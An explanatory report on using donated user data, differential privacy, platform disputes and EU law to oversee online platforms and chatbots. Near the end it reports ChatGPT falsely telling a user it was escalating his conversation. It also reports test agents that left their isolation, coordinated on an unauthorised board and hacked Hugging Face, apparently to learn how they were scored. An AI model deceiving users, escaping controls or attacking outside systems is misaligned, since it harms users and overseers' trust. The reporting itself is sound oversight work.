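Deletion protects donors from anything that might happen to the records later. Mollaeefar and colleagues say they will permanently delete the collected conversations once their study is published and will not release any of the text. They acknowledge that this makes their findings harder to verify. Deletion would also prevent anyone from searching the conversations for a harm that nobody had recognised in 2025. If a harm builds up over years, early deletion could remove the records from before it began.

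Researchers could delete the text but keep the labels, which would preserve trends. They should also tell donors that published results and copies others have already made can't be recalled. If researchers have removed every link between a record and its donor, they may not be able to find the record when the donor asks them to delete it.

### Differential privacy

Even a published total can expose someone. Suppose a drivers' cooperative reports that 41 members have had a mental health crisis, and then reports 42 after one new driver joins. Anyone who knows who joined can work out that the new driver has had a crisis.

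Differential privacy hides any one person's data by adding noise to results. A setting called epsilon (ε) determines how much noise is needed. Adding, removing or changing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so a smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

#### Adding noise to a total

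Suppose an organisation examines 5,000 people's records and finds that 5 people were harmed. One person can change this count by at most 1. Before publishing it, the organisation adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is

√2 / ε

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 14 |
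| Range of 95% of published results when the true count is 5 | 2 to 8 | −25 to 35 |
| Chance of publishing 5 or more when the true count is 0 | 0.3% | 30% |

At ε = 0.1, the noise would bury the five cases. If 500 people had been harmed, the same noise would hardly matter.

The noise also has to grow when an organisation publishes more results about the same people. Under the simplest rule, the results' ε values add up, so an organisation that wants ten weekly counts to have a combined ε of 1 can give each count only 0.1. If the organisation counts harmful messages instead of people, and one person can contribute 1,000 messages, hiding that person takes 1,000 times as much noise. Researchers can avoid this by limiting how many messages they count from each person, but they will then underestimate harms concentrated in a few heavy users.

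Differential privacy works better for a small loss to many people. Suppose a cooperative publishes the average weekly pay of 1,100 drivers and counts anyone who earns more than $2,000 as earning $2,000. One driver can change the total by at most $2,000. At ε = 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about $2.60, so a $24 pay cut would be visible. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation would be about $26, larger than the cut.

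#### Randomising each answer

In the examples above, the organisation sees everyone's true data before adding the noise. If donors don't trust it with that, their devices can randomise their answers before sending them. With ε at 1, each device answers the question "Was this person harmed?" truthfully 73.1 per cent of the time and gives the opposite answer 26.9 per cent of the time. A "yes" from one person therefore proves very little, but researchers can still estimate the overall rate:

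estimated rate = (share answering yes − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269)

Suppose 10,000 people take part. If nobody has been harmed, we should expect about 2,689 "yes" answers. If 10 have been harmed (0.1 per cent), we should expect about 2,694. But the random answers alone typically move the number up or down by about 44. The estimated rate has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, almost ten times the rate of harm. We would need about 7 million people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a harm this rare. The method is much more useful for something that happens to 10 per cent of users.

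Both versions hide one donor at a time, which may not protect the other people in the records. If 40 drivers complain about the same manager, hiding any one driver's data won't hide the manager.

### Trusting whoever collects the data

All these safeguards depend on the software doing what its makers promise. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with about 6 million users, was copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The extension's publisher shared the data with an affiliated data broker for commercial use. An automatic update had added the code that July, so people who installed the extension before then could not have found the code by checking first.

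An honest research extension may ask for the same permission to read pages as a malicious one, and most volunteers can't tell them apart. A research project could therefore teach people to install harmful software. To reduce that risk and make their extension easier to trust, researchers can publish its code, limit it to the sites they study and have outsiders check each update.

Honest collectors may also have to give data to a court. In 2011 US authorities subpoenaed interviews that Boston College had recorded with former Northern Irish paramilitaries, who had been promised confidentiality. The college eventually had to hand over some recordings for a murder investigation. Some US research qualifies for a certificate of confidentiality, which protects identifiable data from most such demands, but a drivers' group collecting evidence for a campaign might not qualify.

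Companies face similar orders. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to The New York Times and others suing it for copyright infringement. The users who wrote them were not involved in the case. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that some of these users' traits would still have been easy to infer.

### When the holder goes bankrupt

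A collector's promises also may not bind the next owner of its data. Character.AI, whose users donated chats to some of the studies of AI companions, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It sought to sell or license all or most of its assets, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

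The initial bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Citing court filings, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder had offered $10 million, and that the agreement did not require it to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use the data. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors.

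A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that state law prohibited it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, cites a court filing about a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

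On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied selling data "to a data buyer", saying the new owner would keep the service running. But it confirmed that users' chat histories would transfer with the platform. It said the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

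Earlier reports that the buyer would get the chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts are therefore out of date, if the company keeps to these terms. However, the announcement does not address children who registered with a false age. It also does not mention chats that adult users wrote before turning 18, which the states also wanted to protect. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

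A court may approve such a transfer despite objections, as happened when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. More than 80 per cent of its customers had joined its medical research programmes. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, according to the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, though many later dropped their opposition. The buyer was a non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder. The court approved the sale on 27 June 2025 and found that it complied with the company's privacy policies, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*.

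US bankruptcy law gives customers more protection if the company's policy prohibited sharing personal data with outsiders, but a court can still allow a sale after appointing a privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing. A data cooperative should therefore promise from the start never to transfer members' records. It should also delete old records on a fixed schedule while it is still solvent, so that creditors can't sell them if it runs out of money.

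## How companies resist or assist, and what the law allows

Pooled records carry privacy risks, and companies have cited those risks when trying to stop outsiders from collecting data about their products. Facebook (now Meta) did so in 2021 in disputes with two projects that relied on volunteers' browser extensions.

### Facebook and the NYU researchers

NYU's Ad Observer grew out of a similar extension that the news organisation ProPublica launched in 2017. In 2019 Facebook blocked that extension from collecting information about how advertisers chose their audiences, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). NYU researchers later took over the project and released their own version in 2020.

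In the summer of 2020, Facebook told NYU researchers that their extension for studying political ad targeting would break its terms of service, and in October it gave them 45 days to stop collecting data. More than 6,500 people had volunteered by then, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). By August 2021 the project had about 16,000 volunteers, but talks had failed and Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts.

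According to *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021), Facebook's reasons were that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had offered the researchers its own data on how advertisers targeted people before the 2020 election, but they declined it.

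Laura Edelson, who led the NYU project, told The Markup that Facebook was defending the privacy of advertisers, whose pages are public. Rappler reported that Mozilla had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. Both sides' descriptions could be accurate if Facebook counted an advertiser's name and page as user data.

Clark also linked the decision to a privacy order from the FTC. That week Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected this in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, wrote that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then, Facebook had said that the researchers had broken its own privacy terms,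 not the order, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. Levine also wrote that the FTC does not resolve individual disputes of this kind, so the letter did not restore the researchers' accounts.

The extension kept running, but the researchers had needed their personal accounts to download Facebook's library of political ads, the main source for their public website, the Ad Observatory. The website shut down, as did a private tool civil society groups used to monitor misinformation. Edelson argued that if Facebook had really been worried about privacy, it would have sued or asked Google and Mozilla to remove the extension from their stores. Disabling a few accounts was easier, but it didn't stop the collection Facebook had objected to.

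The dispute also showed why researchers wanted their own data. Edelson said the volunteers' records and other sources showed that Facebook caught about 90 per cent of the political ads that advertisers had not declared. The rest, hundreds of thousands of ads, never reached the library, so nobody could have found the gap by studying the library alone.

### The end of AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

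In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, began asking volunteers to install a browser add-on that copied their Instagram feeds. About 1,500 people did so over 14 months. The results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing people's bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied both findings.

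In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its terms prohibited automated data collection. It also argued that AlgorithmWatch's add-on violated the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action. It ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised versions. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them."

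No court considered Facebook's arguments. AlgorithmWatch said its server deleted other people's data as soon as it arrived. That reduces the risk to those people, but receiving and deleting personal data still counts as processing under the GDPR. The project would therefore have needed a legal basis. It may well have had one, and its case would have been stronger if the add-on had removed the data before anything left the volunteer's computer. But AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars.

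### How obstruction can bias a study

Companies can also make monitoring harder without ending it, in which case the study still produces results, but they may be wrong. Some of the practices in the table have ordinary commercial or technical explanations, but they can distort results even if the company didn't intend to obstruct anyone.

| Practice | Evidence | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that ban automated collection | Common | Cautious researchers avoid the strictest companies |
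| Account suspension | Facebook and NYU | If the most active testers lose their accounts, the remaining ones find fewer problems |
| Legal threats | AlgorithmWatch's account, which Facebook disputes | Small groups avoid questions that might provoke a lawsuit |
| Changes to a page's code | Facebook's 2019 block on ProPublica's extension | The software misses some items, so a harm seems to decline |
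| Closed data interfaces | Facebook's cuts to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts | Researchers lose the totals they need to put volunteers' data in context |
| Thin or late exports | Instagram's missing Reels history, Uber drivers' disputes over access | Gaps hide gradual changes, and impatient donors drop out |
| Different treatment of suspected testers | Uber did this to officials, but there is no known case involving volunteers | Testers get better results than ordinary customers |

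Restrictive terms often reflect caution more than hostility to research. In *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) recall that a representative of a large platform welcomed a study that had broken the platform's terms. The platform kept the ban to stop competitors from copying its data. Another company gave one of the researchers permission to collect data, but its lawyers advised against confirming this to a journal. A ban takes almost no work, whereas a company would have to write and enforce an exception for researchers.

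The ban still affects who does the research. Tenured professors can usually rely on their university's lawyers, but researchers on short contracts often can't. Urman and colleagues worry that this narrows the range of questions researchers ask, because tenured staff are less diverse.

A change to a page's code can create a false trend. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each see ten scam ads a month. If half of them get a new page layout that the extension can't read, the recorded total falls from 10,000 to 5,000, although the volunteers see as many scam ads as before. Researchers can catch this by having the extension count the posts it fails to read.

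Special treatment of testers would be harder to catch. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials investigating whether its drivers were operating illegally. The app showed these officials cars that did not exist. A shop could similarly hide higher prices from testers. Suppose 10 per cent of customers pay extra, but the shop recognises 80 per cent of testers and always shows them the standard price. Only 2 per cent of testers would then see the higher price. Researchers could check for this by comparing the test results with regular customers' receipts from before the test.

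Data supplied by companies can also have gaps. A few days before the UK general election of December 2019, almost half of the British ads in Facebook's ad library disappeared. AlgorithmWatch cites this as a reason not to rely on companies' data alone.

### Breaking a website's terms in the US

American researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if they broke a website's terms. Christian Sandvig, a professor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues challenged the law because they wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In March 2020 a federal court ruled that this would not be a crime, even if the sites' terms forbade it.

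The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people who are entitled to use certain information on a computer do not break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 an appeals court found that the company hiQ probably did not break the law either when it collected data from public LinkedIn pages. But a lower court later ruled that hiQ had breached its contract with LinkedIn.

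Researchers are therefore much less likely to face prosecution, but a company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Even a lawsuit the researchers would win might cost more than they can afford. Sandvig wants a "right to audit" that companies could not override in their terms of service. Urman and colleagues are sympathetic but think the matter is more complicated, partly because they do not think researchers always act in society's interest.

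Volunteers who test a chatbot from their own accounts are unlikely to be committing a crime, but they may lose those accounts. The US has no general federal law that entitles researchers to data from large platforms or chatbot companies.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

EU law gives some researchers a right to data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts special duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40 offers researchers two kinds of access, which the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

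| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers at research institutions |
| Where they apply | To the company | To a national regulator |
| What they can get | Data anyone can see on the service, such as public posts | Internal data relevant to the study |

In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge. A union could not become a vetted researcher by itself, though it could work with a university.

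Detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. In Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, the regulator assesses the application and then sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, enter mediation or appeal, according to Mondaq.

Companies can object that they do not have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that researchers and regulators have few ways to check these objections. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but these don't have to be complete, so researchers may not know what to ask for. It is also unclear whether the rules cover conclusions a company has drawn about its users.

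#### Enforcement against X and Meta

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches concerned researchers' access to data. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data independently, and that its official application process put further obstacles in their way. X had 90 working days to fix this.

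In July 2026 the European Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The €120 million fine is still being challenged in court, and the US government has announced that it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

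The decision suggests that a large platform can't use its terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting public data. It might not have protected AlgorithmWatch's project, because the add-on copied personalised feeds that only the volunteers could see.

The Commission also announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025 because their procedures may leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok argued that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding, but these cover reports of illegal content and appeals against moderation, not researcher access. An investigation continues into whether Meta gives outsiders an adequate tool for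 monitoring elections in real time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

If a company turns researchers away, they may have to wait for regulators to act. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court themselves.

#### What the DSA covers at ChatGPT

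*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot it had designated. OpenAI's new duties, including researcher access, apply from January 2027. The Commission had designated no other chatbot by mid-October.

It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data about ChatGPT's choice of news sources but not about a long conversation that reinforced someone's delusion.

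The right to public data will be of limited use for studying chatbots, because most conversations are private. Access to non-public data could be much more useful. For example, vetted researchers could ask how many people in each age group had conversations above a certain length, which would give them a total to compare volunteers' reports against. AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

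### Security, trade secrets and manipulation

Facebook had good reason to worry about researchers collecting data. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an academic's personality quiz. The quiz also collected information about the friends of people who took it. Ad Observer was very different, but a platform can't always tell from an extension's traffic whether it does what it claims. An independent review of the software, such as Mozilla's, addresses this better than a ban on all automated collection.

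The case for secrecy is weaker when a company has already shown the information to its customers. A single Uber fare is not a trade secret, but thousands of fares might reveal something about how Uber sets prices, which competitors would like to know. Edelson acknowledged that Facebook had a rational economic interest in controlling information about its ad market. Such interests could justify limits on who sees the raw data, but they are a poor reason to prevent researchers from publishing evidence of harm.

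AI companies also worry that competitors will use their models' answers as training data. The concern is reasonable even for small studies, because a few hundred donors can supply hundreds of thousands of exchanges. Researchers could reduce the risk by keeping the text in a restricted environment and forbidding its use for training.

Openness can also help people who want to misuse a system. If testers publish a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, others will copy it. If a company explains exactly how it detects false reports, people who send them will adapt. These are good reasons to delay publishing some details, but a company could cite them to delay embarrassing findings indefinitely.

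### Protecting people who test in good faith

Software companies deal with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately, and the company gets time to fix it before the researcher publishes. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a version for general-purpose AI that covers more than security. It has three parts:

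- Testers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect.

The shared system matters because many products can run on the same model, and a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

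A related proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asks companies not to suspend people's accounts for good-faith research. Testers often do things that look like abuse, such as repeatedly asking a chatbot for dangerous advice. The proposal also suggests letting independent reviewers judge who qualifies. Without them, the company would decide for itself whether a critic was acting in good faith.

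Some companies have invited criticism. After studying its image-cropping model, Twitter released the code and offered prizes in 2021 for finding further harms. The winning entry showed that the model favored faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned, a bias that Twitter's own comparison of race and gender had not covered.

Anyone could reproduce the cropping result, but a diffuse harm may not appear when someone tries to reproduce it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of 10,000 similar conversations, engineers who try the reported prompt 100 times have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A disclosure programme that closes reports it can't reproduce would reject most evidence of such a harm. To avoid this, it would need to accept pooled evidence, including the number of conversations examined, how researchers chose them and which version of the model produced them.

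### A button for donating chats

*Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, proposes that AI companies build data donation into their products, so that users can send their chat histories to researchers with very little effort. Browser extensions, by contrast, are expensive to build and expose researchers to legal threats. The centre's experience with social media suggests that simpler requests produce better samples, because more people complete them.

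The centre argues that companies would benefit too. Much of the public evidence about chatbots comes from people trying to make them fail. Donated chats could show how often the same failures happen in ordinary use, and some of the results would probably be reassuring.

The centre is too optimistic in arguing that chats raise no complex privacy issues. Its reasons are that chats have no social component and that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of what they write and receive. But people paste in messages from friends and relatives, whom those terms don't cover, so a donation button would still need the safeguards that researchers use for exports.

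A donation button could also help reduce participation bias if the company invited users at random. If it invited 1 million people and 10,000 donated, the company could publish totals comparing the donors with the other 990,000 by chatbot use, language and age. Researchers could then remove some of the bias by weighting the donors' data to match everyone invited.

A company that invites users to donate their chats would control who is invited. If it showed invitations only after short, successful conversations, or left out people who had complained, the donated chats would make the product look safer than it is. An independent organisation should therefore choose the sample, or at least check the company's records of whom it invited.

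## Whether pooled data could help oversee general-purpose AI

The main reason to think pooled records could help oversee general-purpose AI is that users often meet a problem before the developer does. The same person may ask a chatbot about a tax return, a rash and a quarrel, and no company can test in advance for everything people will do with such a system. But general-purpose AI is harder to monitor this way than a pay formula or a news feed, and its developers hold far more data than any group of volunteers.

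### What users noticed first

In March 2025, OpenAI executives were getting emails from ChatGPT users about strange, revelatory conversations, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI had the conversations and knew how many users it had, but it wasn't looking for this problem. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' copy of the article.

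A study of heavy users by OpenAI and an MIT lab also appeared that March, with troubling results. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected.

One of those users was Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. He spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion before Google's chatbot Gemini helped him out of it, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks gave his transcripts to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler (2025) writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. Adler also found that OpenAI's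 safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, though that doesn't show that OpenAI was running the tools on them at the time.

Outsiders can also compare companies. Each developer defines harm in its own way and usually studies only its own product, but outside researchers can apply one definition to several chatbots. *DelusionEval* did this by replaying the same conversations to different models. Outsiders can publish results that a company would rather not look for. Instacart presumably knew which customers saw which prices, but it ended its price tests only after volunteers showed the public the differences.

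### Why general-purpose AI is harder to monitor

Chatbot answers are harder to compare than fares or grocery prices, because their wording differs even when they give the same advice. People also disagree about which answers are harmful. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Researchers also need a new definition, and usually a new classifier, for each kind of harm.

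It is often unclear what to compare a chatbot's effects with. British Uber drivers could compare their pay with what they had earned under the old formula, but someone who took bad advice from a chatbot might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. Each of these alternatives gives a different estimate of the harm.

Frequent updates leave researchers little time to measure the harm from any one version. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000 a year and researchers follow 25,000 users, they would expect 25 cases in a year, but only about three during the life of a version that the company replaces after six weeks. They could estimate an average across versions but could hardly tell which version was worst.

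Volunteers also can't supply data on much of the use of general-purpose AI. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) identifies several groups with relevant information, including the companies that host models, the companies that build applications on them, users, and anyone affected by the results. A recruiter might use GPT-4 to screen applicants and reject some because of their names. Those applicants have no chat history to donate and may not know that a model was involved.

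| Where people use the model | Who holds the records | What volunteers could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The developer and the user | Chat histories and accounts of what happened next |
| Employer's account | The employer, and the developer unless their contract prevents it | Little without the employer's permission |
| Another company's app | The app's owner, and sometimes the developer | What appeared on screen, often without the model's name |
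| Decision about a non-user | The organisation that made the decision | Decision letters, or matched test applications |
| Developer's internal tests | The developer | Nothing |

Non-users can still pool their own data. If a few thousand job applicants shared their CVs and the replies they received, researchers might find that groups with similar qualifications received different replies. They would then need the employer's records to find out whether a model had caused the difference. Such studies would be much easier if organisations were required to tell people which model and version they used.

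### What companies can see for themselves

#### Anthropic's Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public description of a company's own monitoring. Anthropic built the tool, also called Clio, to find patterns in conversations with Claude without staff reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Before analysts see the results, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a further check removes any description that still contains private information.

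The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups it produced contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, Anthropic could analyse 100 million for roughly $49,000.

Clio has detected abuse that could not be seen in any single conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

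This is the same principle as pooling volunteers' records, with much better coverage. But most of the safety examples involve people misusing Claude, and few involve Claude harming its users. Anthropic also checked its safety classifiers for mistakes by treating an earlier Claude model's ratings as correct, so it would have missed any mistakes the model and the classifiers shared.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Clio analyzes only conversations, not what people do afterwards. It isn't suited to very rare cases and can't prove that a problem is absent. The published figures leave out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its programming interface. Anthropic runs safety checks on some of that traffic, but not on accounts whose contracts forbid keeping the data.

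#### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates the percentage of users who show signs of distress in a given week, which no outside group could have calculated. The company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

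| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people would show signs of psychosis in any week whether or not they used a chatbot, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use one.

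The estimates are very sensitive to false positives. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 unaffected users each week, and nobody corrected for it, those mistakes would make up about 70 per cent of the 0.07 per cent estimate. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but its post doesn't give the rate of false positives or missed cases. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a later fall might reflect a new definition.

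A weekly figure doesn't determine how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total is 560,000. If they are different people each week, it is about 29 million. OpenAI could narrow this down by counting accounts, but outsiders can't.

OpenAI reports in the same post that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65 per cent the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards for mental health conversations. OpenAI wrote those standards and chose the measure. The improvement may well be real, since clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But neither result shows whether users were better off a month later, which researchers could find out by asking them.

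#### Too few people to read the chats

Finding people in distress is only useful if somebody can respond. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI would need almost 1,200 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of 560,000 people a week.

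OpenAI also pays people to read users' prompts to improve its models, according to leaked documents that Cox (2026) reported on in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put their number in the hundreds. Rating samples is easier than finding the right person in time, but the contrast still suggests that the safety team's size is partly a matter of priorities.

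Outside checks can also show whether a safeguard works in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. At about the same time, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered findings that alerts meant for parents had not reached them. Parents are well placed to notice a missing alert because they know what was happening at home.

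Companies therefore have the totals, while outsiders have independence and can follow what happens in people's lives.

### An incident with no users to report it

Some dangers don't show up in anyone's chat history. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

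User records could not have given warning of this, because the agents were working inside OpenAI's own test, where there were no customers who could complain or donate their conversations.

Months before, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn them about weak security, and the executives told them testing had to go ahead quickly so that models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

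Even OpenAI's own monitoring was late to flag its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The company has since admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

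For dangers like this, secure test environments, protection for employees who speak up and compulsory incident reports are more useful than pooled user data. Independent investigators matter too. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that METR's report quoted the agents' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's contained almost none.

### A combined system

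For harms that do reach users, a workable system would need three parts: a standing random panel to measure rates, an open channel for reporting problems nobody has thought of, and a legal power to get data from the company when either one points to a problem. Vaccine monitoring in the US divides the work similarly. VAERS collects reports from anyone, while the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the health records of a known population to check whether a suspected side effect is more common after vaccination.

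#### The panel

Suppose an oversight body wants to know how often people stop taking a prescribed medicine because a chatbot advised it, and the true rate is 1 user in 1,000 a year. By the standard formula for statistical power, the body would need data from about 23,500 users in each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A panel of 25,000 would leave a small margin.

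Members would donate their chat histories regularly and answer questions about their health, work and relationships. With 25 confirmed cases in a year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the annual rate would run from about 0.65 to 1.5 cases per 1,000 members. This assumes that researchers recognise every case and that the people who join resemble those who refuse. A short questionnaire for people who refuse would help test the second assumption.

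Recruitment would be the hardest part. In the Dutch study that invited members of a random panel, about 11 per cent donated data. At that rate, the body would have to invite about 230,000 chatbot users. The table gives a rough budget for the first year. The unit costs are assumptions, except for the price of automated analysis, which comes from Clio.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to members | 25,000 people at $10 a month | $3 million |
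| Staff, including security and legal work | 15 people at $150,000 | $2.25 million |
| Recruitment | 230,000 invitations at $5 | $1.15 million |
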